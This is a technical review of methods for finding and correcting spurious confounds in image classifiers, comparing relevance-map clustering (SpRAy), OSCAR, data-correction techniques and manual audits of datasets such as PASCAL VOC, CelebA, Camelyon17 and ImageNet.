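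The edge is less clearly a confound than the title suggests. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline is real evidence of the disease, and stripping may help just by removing irrelevant tissue. Tests on Austrian scans give some support to the shortcut interpretation. Accuracy with stripped scans fell from 81.6% to 72.9%, while accuracy with whole heads stayed about the same, at 72.3%. The researchers found that stripping had introduced an offset in measured brain volume between the two datasets. However, the Austrian patients and healthy people came from two separate studies, which may differ in other ways.

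These experiments retrained the network for each version, so they show which information is sufficient for the task. To test what one trained network uses, an analyst could strip the same scans with a second program. If the predictions change, the network is responding to where the software draws the edge.

### Testing a recorded attribute with OSCAR

Sometimes a cluster suggests a confound that no one can see in the image, such as the hospital or the patient's sex. If the dataset records it, the analyst can test it with OSCAR, a method from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, December 2025).

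OSCAR compares three models. The test model (TS) is the one under examination. The baseline (BA) learns the same task from data balanced for the attribute, and the attribute model (SA) learns to predict the attribute itself. For every test image, OSCAR divides each model's relevance map into regions and ranks them by importance. The median rank of each region over all images gives one profile per model. If $r$ is the correlation between two profiles, the partial correlation is

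$$\rho = \frac{r_{\text{TS,SA}}-r_{\text{TS,BA}}\,r_{\text{SA,BA}}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{\text{TS,BA}}^2)(1-r_{\text{SA,BA}}^2)}}$$

This removes the agreement that the baseline already explains, such as when all three models may ignore the corners of a face image. If the test model's profile has a correlation of 0.9 with the baseline's, and the attribute model's profile has a correlation of 0.8 with the baseline's, then the baseline predicts a correlation of 0.72 between the test and attribute profiles. ρ is 0 if their correlation is 0.72, and 0.69 if it is 0.9.

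A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce the observed correlation. It shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as far from zero. OSCAR also resamples the test images 10,000 times to get a confidence interval. The p-values are probably too small in some settings, because neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks and shuffling treats them as independent. For example, a 224-pixel image divided into blocks 16 pixels wide has 196 regions, but the team's Grad-CAM maps for ResNet50 contain only 49 values before enlargement.

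In one experiment, the test model learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 faces, all but 50 of which were blond women or men with other hair colours. OSCAR's ρ was 0.96 with ResNet50. On chest X-rays with a similar link between sex and fluid around the lungs, it was 0.91. As the researchers raised the number of exceptions from 25 to 2,000 per group, ρ became negative for the faces and fell towards zero for the X-rays. A simple classifier could still read gender from the face model's activations almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.975 instead of 0.982. OSCAR therefore responded to a change in the model's reliance on gender that the AUC barely reflected. Removing the single direction that encoded the attribute also had a negligible effect on predictions, which suggests caution about relying on the activation shift alone.

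The team then used OSCAR's maps to reweight regions in the face model, weakening those linked to gender and strengthening those linked to hair. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they moved the same weights to random places, that accuracy averaged 21.1%. On the X-rays, ResNet50 improved slightly and a second network got slightly worse.

Unlike clustering, OSCAR tests a stated hypothesis about the whole dataset and can reject it. It also works when a cue is spread across the image or present in nearly every picture. But it needs a named and labeled attribute, enough data to train a balanced baseline, and aligned images. Its evidence is also correlational, because two models can respond to the same region for different reasons. Because OSCAR takes medians, a tag on 5% of the images would hardly change the profile, so clustering is better suited to finding such a tag.

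### After confirmation

The remedy depends on where the confound came from. Relabeling suits clusters of images that are wrongly labeled or belong to a subtype that deserves its own class. Rebalancing means adding images of the class without the feature, or of other classes with it. Deleting the affected images is simpler, but Anders and colleagues warn that it also discards genuine signs of the class, which does the most harm when data are scarce. The analyst can also edit the images, either by removing the artefact or by adding it to every class, as in the ImageNet experiments. Another option is to correct the model, for example by suppressing the artefact's direction in its activations, which needs little or no retraining. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) combines counterfactual images with feedback from a teacher, and reports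 better results than alternative methods on five datasets without prior knowledge of the confound. After any of these changes, the analyst should repeat both the edit test and the search, because a model that stops relying on one confound may start relying on another.

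## How often planted confounds are found

An edit test can confirm a confound that the search found, but it can't reveal the ones the search missed. To count misses, researchers plant a confound, or choose a dataset with a known one, and check whether the search finds it. Slice benchmarks do this with planted errors, and the CIFAR-10 patch experiment did it with activations. Experiments on relevance maps differ in what counts as success: a visible gap between two groups of maps, a correct label for each image, or a person's decision to reject the model.

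### Coloured digits

Anders and colleagues ran an early test in 2020 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained ten models, each with 20% of the images of a different digit coloured. They then linked each relevance map to its four nearest neighbours and kept two eigenvectors.

The coloured images separated clearly from the white ones for the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. The clustering missed the confound for the digit 8, although that digit's model tended to mistake coloured digits for an 8 and so had learned to use the colour. The true detection rate is very uncertain because only ten models were tested. If they were random trials, six clear results would be compatible with any rate from about 26% to 88%.

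The conditions also favoured detection. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, so a fifth of a class is about 1,200 images. The researchers also knew to ask for two clusters.

### Ten exceptions in a class of 500

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under much harder conditions in April 2026. They wanted to compare methods for correcting a model that relies on a confound. Most of these methods require labels showing which training images contain the confound, and SpRAy was the only broadly usable way they knew to get these labels, apart from labeling by hand.

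| Dataset | Task | Confound |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle growing or still at its earliest stage? | Size of the follicle |

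The follicle images have a natural confound, and the researchers used them unchanged. For each of the other four datasets, they built two 1,000-image versions with 500 images per class. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has one value of the confound and 98% of the other class has the opposite value. In the squares dataset, for example, 490 dark squares are on bright backgrounds, 490 bright squares are on dark backgrounds, and each class has ten exceptions. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two values of the confound, and the other is split 490 to 10.

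Eight of every ten exceptions went into the training set and two into the validation set. Delzer and Bender chose these small numbers because medical datasets are often small, and because correction methods in earlier tests had hundreds of exceptions to learn from.

They trained one ResNet-18 on each version. To measure reliance on the confound, they computed the accuracy for each of the four combinations of class and confound and averaged the results. This average was 51.1% for the symmetric squares and 51.3% for the symmetric smiles, close to what a model would get by using only the confound. It was 72.7% for symmetric blond hair, so that model relied less on its confound, gender.

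### From clusters to labels

Delzer and Bender clustered the images of each class by relevance, decided which value of the confound each cluster represented, and gave that label to every image in the cluster. K-means, agglomerative clustering and HDBSCAN matched the true groups poorly, and only DBSCAN occasionally gave acceptable results. The researchers therefore plotted the spectral embedding with t-SNE and UMAP and drew the cluster borders by hand in ViRelAy.

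K-means failed because it minimises the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres, which can favour splitting a large group over separating a small one. Suppose the 490 ordinary maps are spread evenly between 0 and 10 on one axis of the embedding, and the ten exceptions all lie at 15. Separating the exceptions gives a total of about 4,080. Cutting the ordinary maps in half and adding the exceptions to the upper half gives about 1,560, so k-means produces the wrong division, although a person would see the right one immediately. DBSCAN instead separates dense regions at the gaps between them, which may be why it did better.

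The study gives the size of each hand-drawn group and the share of its images with the right label. Together, these figures show how many exceptions the researchers found and missed.

| Class | Exceptions | Labeled as exceptions | Correct | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, dark | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Squares, symmetric, bright | 10 | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Squares, asymmetric, bright | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
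| Smiling, symmetric, not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Smiling, symmetric, smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, cancer | 10 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric, cancer | 10 | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Follicles, smaller class | 125 | 92 | 70 | 55 |
| Follicles, larger class | 114 | 145 | 92 | 22 |

The table leaves out five classes with ten exceptions each because the researchers got no usable labels for them. These are the healthy tissue in symmetric Camelyon17, one class of asymmetric Smiling, and three classes across the two versions of Blond. In the seven small-dataset classes with labels, the search found 58 of 70 exceptions, along with 36 false alarms, 24 of them in one class of faces. If the five omitted classes count as complete misses, it found 58 of 120 exceptions in the small datasets, or 48%.

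The most worrying miss was on the asymmetric Smiling model. Its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 1.0%, so it relied on the watermark almost completely, but the search gave no usable labels.

Labeling every image is a stricter test than discovering a confound, which requires only a group in which the feature is common enough to notice. That would have been easy with the squares. It would have been harder with the non-smiling faces, where 6 of 30 (20%) had the bold watermark, compared with 2% of the whole class. A reviewer might or might not notice this difference.

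However, Delzer and Bender knew the confound and could compare their clusters with the true labels, so the counts are probably better than they would be in a blind search with the same tools.

### Why the clustering failed

The labels got worse as the confound became more complex. Background brightness is a single, obvious property, but a network has to combine features such as beards, make-up, hairstyle and chin shape to recognise gender. Different faces therefore produce different maps, even when the network relies on gender in all of them.

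This matters most when there are few exceptions. A nearest-neighbour network can pick out a group of ten, because if each map is linked to its six nearest neighbours, ten similar maps can all link within their own group. But each of the ten has to be closer to the others than to any of the 490 ordinary maps. Delzer and Bender suspect that the exceptions in the complex datasets were too varied to meet this condition.

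Imbalance cannot be the whole explanation. In asymmetric Camelyon17, the healthy tissue was split evenly between the two hospitals, yet only about 67% of its labels were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other class, the search found nine of ten exceptions. The colour cast is often faint, which seems to have been a problem even with 250 images from each hospital. By contrast, 99% of the labels were correct for the evenly split class of squares.

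Delzer and Bender expected the watermark on the faces to do better, because a watermark was the best-known success of SpRAy. That watermark, on pictures of horses, is either present or absent, whereas the one on the faces is on every picture and varies continuously in opacity. A cut at 50% puts watermarks of 49% and 51% opacity in different groups, although the network can hardly treat them differently. The follicles have the same problem, because many are close to the boundary between small and large.

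The search also found features that nobody had planted. A few Camelyon17 images from one hospital contain a black bar, and in the symmetric version these images all happened to be in the healthy class. The clustering separated them from the rest instead of separating the two hospitals. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped the faces by background colour rather than gender. Both features may be real confounds, but Delzer and Bender did not test this because they had no labels for either. These cases count as failures when the measure is how many planted confounds were found, although they might count as successes in a search for unknown confounds.

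The choice of layer affected the labels more than any other setting. For the squares, a middle layer gave two clean clusters, while the second-to-last layer split the larger group into pieces. For the other datasets, layers near the output usually worked best. The quality of individual maps was a poor predictor of the quality of the clusters. On the faces, maps that were easy to read often produced useless clusters, while rough-looking maps of the squares produced excellent ones. Clustering seems to work when maps within a group resemble each other and differ from those in other groups.

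The experiments did not vary one factor at a time, so they cannot separate the effects of complexity, rarity and continuous variation. They also used only one network design and one planted confound per dataset. They are strong evidence that the search can fail badly on small datasets, but weaker evidence about classes with thousands of images.

### Correcting a model with imperfect labels

Delzer and Bender then used the labels to correct the models. Four of their five methods need labels that identify the confound:

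- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) retrains the whole network, with extra weight on the groups where it does worst.
- P-ClArC removes the confound's direction from the activations.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) works without such labels. It edits images until the model changes its decision, and a teacher judges whether the true class also changed. If it did not, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

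Each cell in the table gives the average group accuracy with true labels, followed by the accuracy with SpRAy labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
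| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

Across these five datasets, P-ClArC raised accuracy by an average of 13.9 points with true labels and 10.7 with SpRAy labels, about three quarters as much. DFR's average gain fell from 5.9 points with true labels to 2.0 with SpRAy labels, about a third as much. RR-ClArC had the largest single loss, 11.7 points on the smiling faces. On the follicles, it improved the model by 7.3 points with true labels but made it 3.7 points worse with SpRAy labels. These averages overstate SpRAy's performance because they exclude the four dataset versions for which it gave no complete set of labels.

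On the symmetric squares, where SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, RR-ClArC did 7.2 points better with them than with the true labels. That gap can only be chance, so differences of a few points elsewhere could easily be chance too.

This noise probably comes from the validation set, which the researchers used to choose between versions of each corrected model. With only two exceptions per group, one image changes a group's accuracy by 50 points and the average of the four groups by 12.5. On the smiling faces, one of the 20 highest-scoring versions of RR-ClArC in validation would have nearly matched the result with true labels, but the mislabeled validation images led the researchers to choose a worse one.

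CFKD had the best average, with a gain of 21.3 points, but its teacher was a second model trained on balanced data without the confound. In practice, a human expert would have to do that job, and might be slower and less consistent. CFKD also did not improve the model for asymmetric Camelyon17. The researchers could not find out why, because they could not judge whether the edited tissue images were realistic.

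### Do explanations reveal an unsuspected confound?

Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022 that explanations do not reliably expose a confound that the user does not suspect. The team planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

They first checked that the flawed models were flawed. They took images that a model did not assign to the class linked with the signal, added the signal, and counted how often the prediction changed to that class. A model counted as flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as sound if the rate stayed below 10% for every class and all three signals.

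The team then compared relevance maps with an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal. Their measure, structural similarity, is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the results for images that contain the tag.

| Method | Hands, flawed model | Hands, sound model | Dogs, flawed model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
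| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image, and Guided Backpropagation passes only positive signals backwards. All four methods highlighted the tag in the flawed models, but also in models that ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag better in the sound model than in the flawed one. The team did not test LRP, which SpRAy usually uses, so the false-alarm rate for those maps is still unknown.

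For images without the tag, the team compared the maps of flawed and sound models. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods, which is weak by the team's own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But a user normally has no sound version of the model to compare with, and two sound models might also produce different maps. The methods did even worse with the blurred background, which they failed to indicate reliably even when the investigator knew about it.

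In the user study, participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
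| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The ratings are slightly more encouraging than the team's conclusion that only the concept test helped, and only after a warning. Without a warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores rated the flawed model 3, one point lower than the sound one. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, they had doubts about the flawed model but did not reject it.

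*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this pessimism, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation when the signal is unknown. A good score would show that the explanations contain the necessary information, but it would take a user study to find out whether people notice it.

### Failure modes and their signs

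If a confound appears in every image of a class, clustering cannot separate images with it from images without it. The sign of such a confound is a bright area in the class's average relevance map, in a fixed place away from the object. The confound also limits which remedies can work. Delzer and Bender note that, of their five methods, only CFKD can work when the data contains no exceptions to the correlation, because it generates them.

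Diffuse confounds, such as brightness, blur or a colour cast, spread relevance over the whole image, so a person reading the maps sees no particular spot to investigate. Clustering can still reveal them, and background brightness was the easiest confound to find in the 2026 study. The useful differences are therefore in the images themselves rather than in the hot spots on their maps. A program can compute each cluster's average brightness, colour and sharpness and compare them with the rest of the class. If one differs clearly, an analyst can change it in the images and see whether the predictions change.

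When a confound overlaps the object, a pixel relevance map looks right even if the model relies on the confound. Relevance falls on a coloured digit whether the model uses its shape or its colour, and relevance on a follicle does not show whether the model uses the number of cell layers or the follicle's size. Relevance at a hidden layer can separate such features because different channels may represent them, so clusters that appear in hidden-layer relevance but not in pixel relevance are one sign of an overlapping confound. Changing the object's colour or size while keeping its shape directly tests whether the model relies on that feature.

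When a dataset has several confounds, one can hide another, as the black bar did in Camelyon17. A clear cluster that is too small to explain the model's errors is a sign of this. Only a few images had the bar, but the model's accuracy on its worst group was 9.2%, so something else had to be wrong. An analyst can set aside the images in such a cluster and run the search again on the rest. The 2026 study does not show how well this works, because each of its datasets had only one planted confound.

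A model can also misclassify an image because a confound is missing, and a map of that image can't highlight something that isn't there. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* demonstrates this with a classifier for sheep and cows. The experimenters put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep and left the test pictures unchanged. The classifier learned to rely on the square and often labeled sheep without it as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep, which doesn't reveal that the missing square caused the error.

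The experimenters traced the mistake to the training pictures instead. Let $g_{\text{test}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the test picture with respect to the network's weights, and $g_{\text{train}}$ the same gradient for a training picture. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$S = \frac{g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_{\text{train}}}{\lVert g_{\text{test}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert}$$

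A small training step on the training picture would also reduce the loss on the test picture if $S$ is positive, and increase it if $S$ is negative. The method then computes how $S$ changes with each pixel of the training picture, which gives a map of the regions responsible for the influence. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square.

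A separate check on CIFAR-10 supports these maps. The experimenters kept only the 20% of pixels that a map ranked highest in a training picture and took one training step on the result. The loss on the test picture fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% of the pixels instead.

A CIFAR-10 experiment added a patch to some of the training pictures of dogs, testing 17 shares from none to all. Patched ships gave an earlier warning than unpatched dogs, because the model soon mistook the ships for dogs but still recognised unpatched dogs until nearly all the training dogs had the patch. For each share, the experimenters took five patched ships and made pixel maps of the ten most harmful training pictures for each ship. As the model relied more on the patch, more of the highest-ranked pixels lay inside it.

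The comparison with Grad-CAM is weaker evidence against a clustered search than it seems, because Grad-CAM explained a test picture that did not contain the square. Maps of the training sheep would probably have highlighted the corner, so a search that includes the training set has a chance of finding it. If only pictures without the confound can be mapped, the sign of a confound is a set of misclassified images whose maps look sensible. The analyst should then search the training pictures that most influenced the mistakes for something that correctly classified images of the same class contain and the misclassified ones lack.

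## How the search compares with manual audits

An auditor can search for confounds manually by looking through the images, checking the metadata and collection history, or reading relevance maps one at a time. Clustering replaces only part of this work, because a person still has to judge every candidate cluster. In practice, the comparison depends on what each method finds for the hours it takes.

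### Looking through the images

In a manual audit, the auditor views the images in a class as thumbnails and notes anything besides the object that keeps appearing. This requires no model and no software beyond an image viewer. At two seconds per image, the 9,963 photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007 take about five and a half hours to review. ImageNet's 1.3 million training images take about 720 hours, or 18 weeks of full-time work. Anders and colleagues call it hopeless to inspect datasets that large directly.

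An auditor can find common artefacts by looking at a random sample of images. In the skin photographs that Sohoni and colleagues studied, 48% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, so a sample of 20 benign pictures would show about ten patches. An auditor could spot that in a minute, before a clustering algorithm had any maps to work on. Rulers are just as visible. If doctors measure worrying lesions more often than harmless ones, counting the rulers in 100 malignant and 100 benign pictures would reveal the difference. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) cites a 2020 finding by Bissoto, Valle and Avila that skin-lesion classifiers rely on artefacts of this kind.

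Finding rare marks requires much larger samples. If 1% of a large class has a mark, 300 random images have a 95% chance of including at least one example. One example isn't enough to show a pattern, though, and a 95% chance of including at least three takes about 630 images.

People can miss even a common mark when looking straight at it. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the people who assessed PASCAL VOC focused on the objects they expected to see and not on the rest of the picture.

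Browsing the images doesn't show whether a model uses a feature, so the auditor's list will include some features that do no harm. But an auditor can remove a confound before any model has learned it, which no analysis of a trained model can do.

### Checking metadata and collection history

In a manual audit of a dataset's metadata, the auditor compares every recorded field, such as hospital, scanner, date, photographer, file format, or image size, with the label. The auditor also asks whoever built the dataset where the images of each class came from. The amount of work depends on the number of fields and sources, and hardly at all on the number of images.

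Suppose two hospitals each contribute half of a set of chest X-rays, and 30% of the first hospital's patients have pneumonia but only 1% of the second's. The first hospital then supplies 97% of the pneumonia cases and 41% of the other images. A program that ranked the X-rays by hospital alone would reach an AUC of 0.78. An auditor can run this calculation for every metadata field in a few minutes, and any field with a high AUC is a potential confound.

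The next step is to check whether the images reveal the field. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) describes a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to detect pneumonia had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that one hospital places on its scans. The network performed poorly on X-rays from new hospitals. The paper also cites a 2021 study in which DeGrave and colleagues found that a COVID-19 classifier used text markers on X-rays. Kauffmann and colleagues later traced errors to similar annotations.

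Neither example needed clustering. A table of diagnoses by hospital would have raised the suspicion, and images from another hospital could test it.

Checking how the data was collected can also expose problems that no relevance map would explain. In the skull-stripping study, the Austrian patients and healthy people came from separate projects, so any difference in scanners or procedures between the projects correlates with the diagnosis, even if no one can see it in the scans.

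The method fails when nobody recorded the relevant fact. Few datasets have a column for "ruler in picture" or "watermark at bottom left", and people often lose the records when they copy and merge public collections.

### Reading relevance maps one by one

With a trained model, the auditor can view each image beside its relevance map. At ten seconds per pair, a class of 1,000 images takes nearly three hours, and all of ImageNet takes about 3,600 hours. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe this manual inspection as laborious and costly, although they used it for several of their own findings.

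Inspecting relevance maps by hand improves on browsing the images because a bright spot in an empty corner draws the auditor's attention away from the object. It also has an advantage over clustering, since a single image can be enough to raise a suspicion. An auditor who sees relevance on one scanner mark can look for others, while a clustering algorithm needs several similar maps to form a group.

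The main weakness of manual audits is that people tend not to recognise what they weren't expecting, as Adebayo and colleagues found in a user study with dog-breed classifiers.

Averaging the maps of a class is a useful compromise. It takes seconds to compute, leaves one picture per class to inspect, and makes anything in a fixed position stand out. But it hides marks whose position varies between images, and it makes rare ones faint.

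### Two confounds in PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC provides the closest thing to a direct comparison, because people have applied all of these methods except the metadata check to the same photographs.

Lapuschkin and colleagues say the copyright tag on the horse pictures went undetected for almost a decade, even though researchers were using the dataset as a benchmark. Bach and colleagues found it in December 2015 by reading relevance maps. The map of one horse picture had nearly all its relevance in the bottom left corner, and they saw the tag there when they looked closely at the photograph. They then averaged the maps of a random sample of horse pictures, and the same corner stood out. Clustering recovered the tag in 2019, when the researchers already knew about it.

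Manual auditing missed the padding around the aeroplanes, which clustering later found. In 2015, Bach and colleagues compared the relevance outside and inside each object's box. Aeroplanes were among the classes for which the network used the least context, and the team concluded that such networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its surroundings. The 2019 paper lists the same scores as the 2015 study for its network in every class, and reports that a manual inspection of maps from all 20 classes had missed the padding.

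Neither the measure nor the readers detected the pattern, probably because the border held only part of the relevance in any one map, so each map looked reasonable. The pattern became obvious only when the algorithm grouped the maps that had a bright border.

| Method | Horse tag | Aeroplane padding |
|---|---|---|
| Using and browsing the photographs | Missed | Not present in the files |
| Reading single maps | Found in 2015 | Missed |
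| Clustering the maps | Recovered in 2019 | Found in 2019 |

Clustering did better here, but two confounds are far too few to estimate how often either method succeeds. The comparison also wasn't independent, because all five authors from 2015 worked on the 2019 paper, which introduced the clustering method. Its first author, Sebastian Lapuschkin, appears in the 2015 paper as Sebastian Bach. All five were skilled at reading relevance maps, so an ordinary auditor might have missed the tag as well. By 2019 they also knew the dataset and its models well, which may have helped them interpret the clusters.

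### Asking people to label what a network uses

Singla and Feizi took an approach between reading every map and clustering them all. For 232 ImageNet classes, a program selected the features most important to a network's predictions, and people judged whether each one belonged to the class.

The researchers used an adversarially trained network, which is one trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input. The units in the last hidden layer of such a network tend to respond to things people can recognise. For each class, they multiplied each unit's average activation by its weight in the class score and kept the five units with the highest results, giving 1,160 class-unit pairs.

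Five paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each pair, and the majority decided whether the feature was part of the object. Each worker saw the five images that activated the unit most, a heatmap for each, and altered versions that exaggerated whatever the unit responded to, for a total of 15 pictures according to *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022). The altered versions help when a heatmap covers two things. In one example, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and the altered image showed that the unit responded to the wires. The workers also had a definition of the class, links to Wikipedia and three ordinary pictures.

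Human reviewers marked 160 features in 93 classes as not belonging to the object. For the class "drake", a male duck, an ordinary network had an accuracy of 95.4%. Adding mild noise to image regions that showed a confound, such as water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to parts of the bird lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points.

Singla and colleagues later extended the labels to all 1,000 classes. In 15 classes, workers judged all five features to be confounds. They judged one unit, which probably responds to mountains, to be a confound for "ski", "marmot" and "Alpine ibex" but part of the object for "valley" and "volcano", so they could not have judged it without knowing the class.

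Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, needed much less human time. They also started from each unit's contribution to the class score, but looked for combinations of units that vary together across the images of a class. If $\psi(x)$ lists the contributions for image $x$, and $\bar\psi$ is their average over the class, principal component analysis finds the directions $v_l$ along which the contributions vary most. The share of the class score that comes from direction $l$ is

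$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\,\big\langle \psi(x)-\bar\psi,\; v_l\big\rangle$$

and the class score equals the sum of these shares plus a constant. For each direction, a program changes a plain grey image step by step to raise $\alpha_l$. If the result shows a bird feeder without a bird, and the network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feeder alone can probably produce the label.

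One machine-learning researcher checked ten directions per class, which took about 45 seconds per class and about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. A second person reviewed the 337 directions the first had marked and removed 15.

| Study | Features judged | People per feature | Human time | Marked as confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | 1,160 | 5 | About 73 hours | 160 in 93 of 232 classes |
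| Singla and colleagues, including the earlier labels | 5,000 | 5 | About 310 hours | 630 in 357 of 1,000 classes |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 10,000 | 1, plus a check of those marked | About 13 hours, plus the check | 322 in 233 of 1,000 classes |

The first study paid $0.10 per task and $8 per hour on average, which works out to 45 seconds per task. Its total hours are calculated from that pace, and the second figure assumes the same pace. At these rates, the wages for all 25,000 judgments would total only about $2,500.

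The confound counts differ partly because the criteria differ. Singla and colleagues counted any feature outside the object, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues counted only features that can trigger the label without the object.

### Why five workers missed the bird feeder

The crowd study found no bird feeder among the features of the hummingbird class, although Neuhaus and colleagues saw one in 15% of the training images and part of one in another 15%. The workers could not judge the feeder because the selection step had left it out.

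Suppose a unit that responds to feeders contributes 4 to the score in 15% of the pictures and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.6. If five units that respond to plumage each contribute about 1.2 in every picture, ranking by average contribution puts the feeder unit sixth, just below the cutoff. Ranking by variance puts it first, because its contribution has a variance of about 2 and the plumage units' contributions hardly vary.

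When Neuhaus and colleagues applied their own selection to the network from the crowd study, the feeder appeared among the top five directions. They report that their directions were more diverse in general and led to more confounds, even under the crowd study's looser criterion. They were comparing their own method with a rival one, but the explanation is sound. It also implies that their ranking by variance could miss a confound with about the same strength in every picture of a class, since such a confound has almost no variance. Ranking by the average would catch it because its average is high.

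Singla and Feizi found more confounds among the features ranked fourth and fifth than among those at the top, which suggests that five features per class are too few. They also warn that their method may miss signals that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender.

### How reliable are the labels?

In a second study, workers compared the heatmaps of 15 images for each feature and said whether they all highlighted the same thing. A majority said they did for 96% of the features that belonged to the object, but for only 87% of the confounds.

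The second reviewer for Neuhaus and colleagues rejected 4% of the marked directions, which suggests that false alarms were rare. The rate of misses is unknown, because nobody rechecked the 9,663 directions that the first reviewer left unmarked after an average of four and a half seconds each.

A stronger check was to look for real photographs that contain the confound but not the object. Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million pictures in OpenImages, another public collection, by $\alpha_l$ and looked through the highest-ranked ones. They found 179 pictures of graffiti without a freight car that four networks all labeled "freight car". These pictures were not edited, so retouching can't explain the result.

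The team built Spurious ImageNet from such pictures, with 75 images for each of 100 confounds. A network's score is the AUC for telling these images apart from real test images of the class, so a network that ignores the confound should reach 1. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, scored 0.80 when trained on ImageNet alone and 0.91 when first trained on a larger version that has separate classes for some of the confounds, such as bird feeders. The researchers kept only images that had fooled at least two of four networks, so networks score lower on them than they would on ordinary pictures of feeders or graffiti.

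### Scanning the data without a classifier

Some tools search a dataset for irregularities without examining the classifier. They cover every image, unlike manual browsing, but they can't show what a model relies on, as clustering relevance maps can.

REVISE, which Wang, Narayanan and Russakovsky introduced in 2020, examines how often objects, people and places occur together, how large the objects are and where the pictures come from, and then reports imbalances. It works mainly from annotations, so it would be a good way to discover that boats nearly always appear with water, but it would not find a copyright tag that nobody had annotated.

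SelfClean, by Gröger and colleagues, trains a network on a dataset's images without using the labels, and ranks images that may be irrelevant, nearly identical to another image or wrongly labeled. These problems aren't confounds in themselves, but removing such images first makes a later search for confounds easier, because near-duplicates and wrong labels both create misleading groups.

A simpler scan, which needs only a few lines of code, averages the images in each class pixel by pixel. A mark in a fixed place shows up faintly in the average, and subtracting the average of the other classes makes it clearer. A tag on a fifth of the pictures would appear at about a fifth of its normal strength. The same program can compare the classes' typical brightness, colour, sharpness, image size and compression, which covers several confounds that people don't notice.

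### Strengths and weaknesses side by side

The entries in this table are judgments based on the evidence so far, not measured rates.

| | Looking at images | Checking metadata | Reading single maps | Clustering maps | Data-only tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounds no model has learned yet | Can find them | Can find them | Misses them | Misses them | Can find them |
| Confounds invisible to people | Misses them | Finds them if recorded | May show where, not what | Can group them, but they are hard to name | Finds those it measures |
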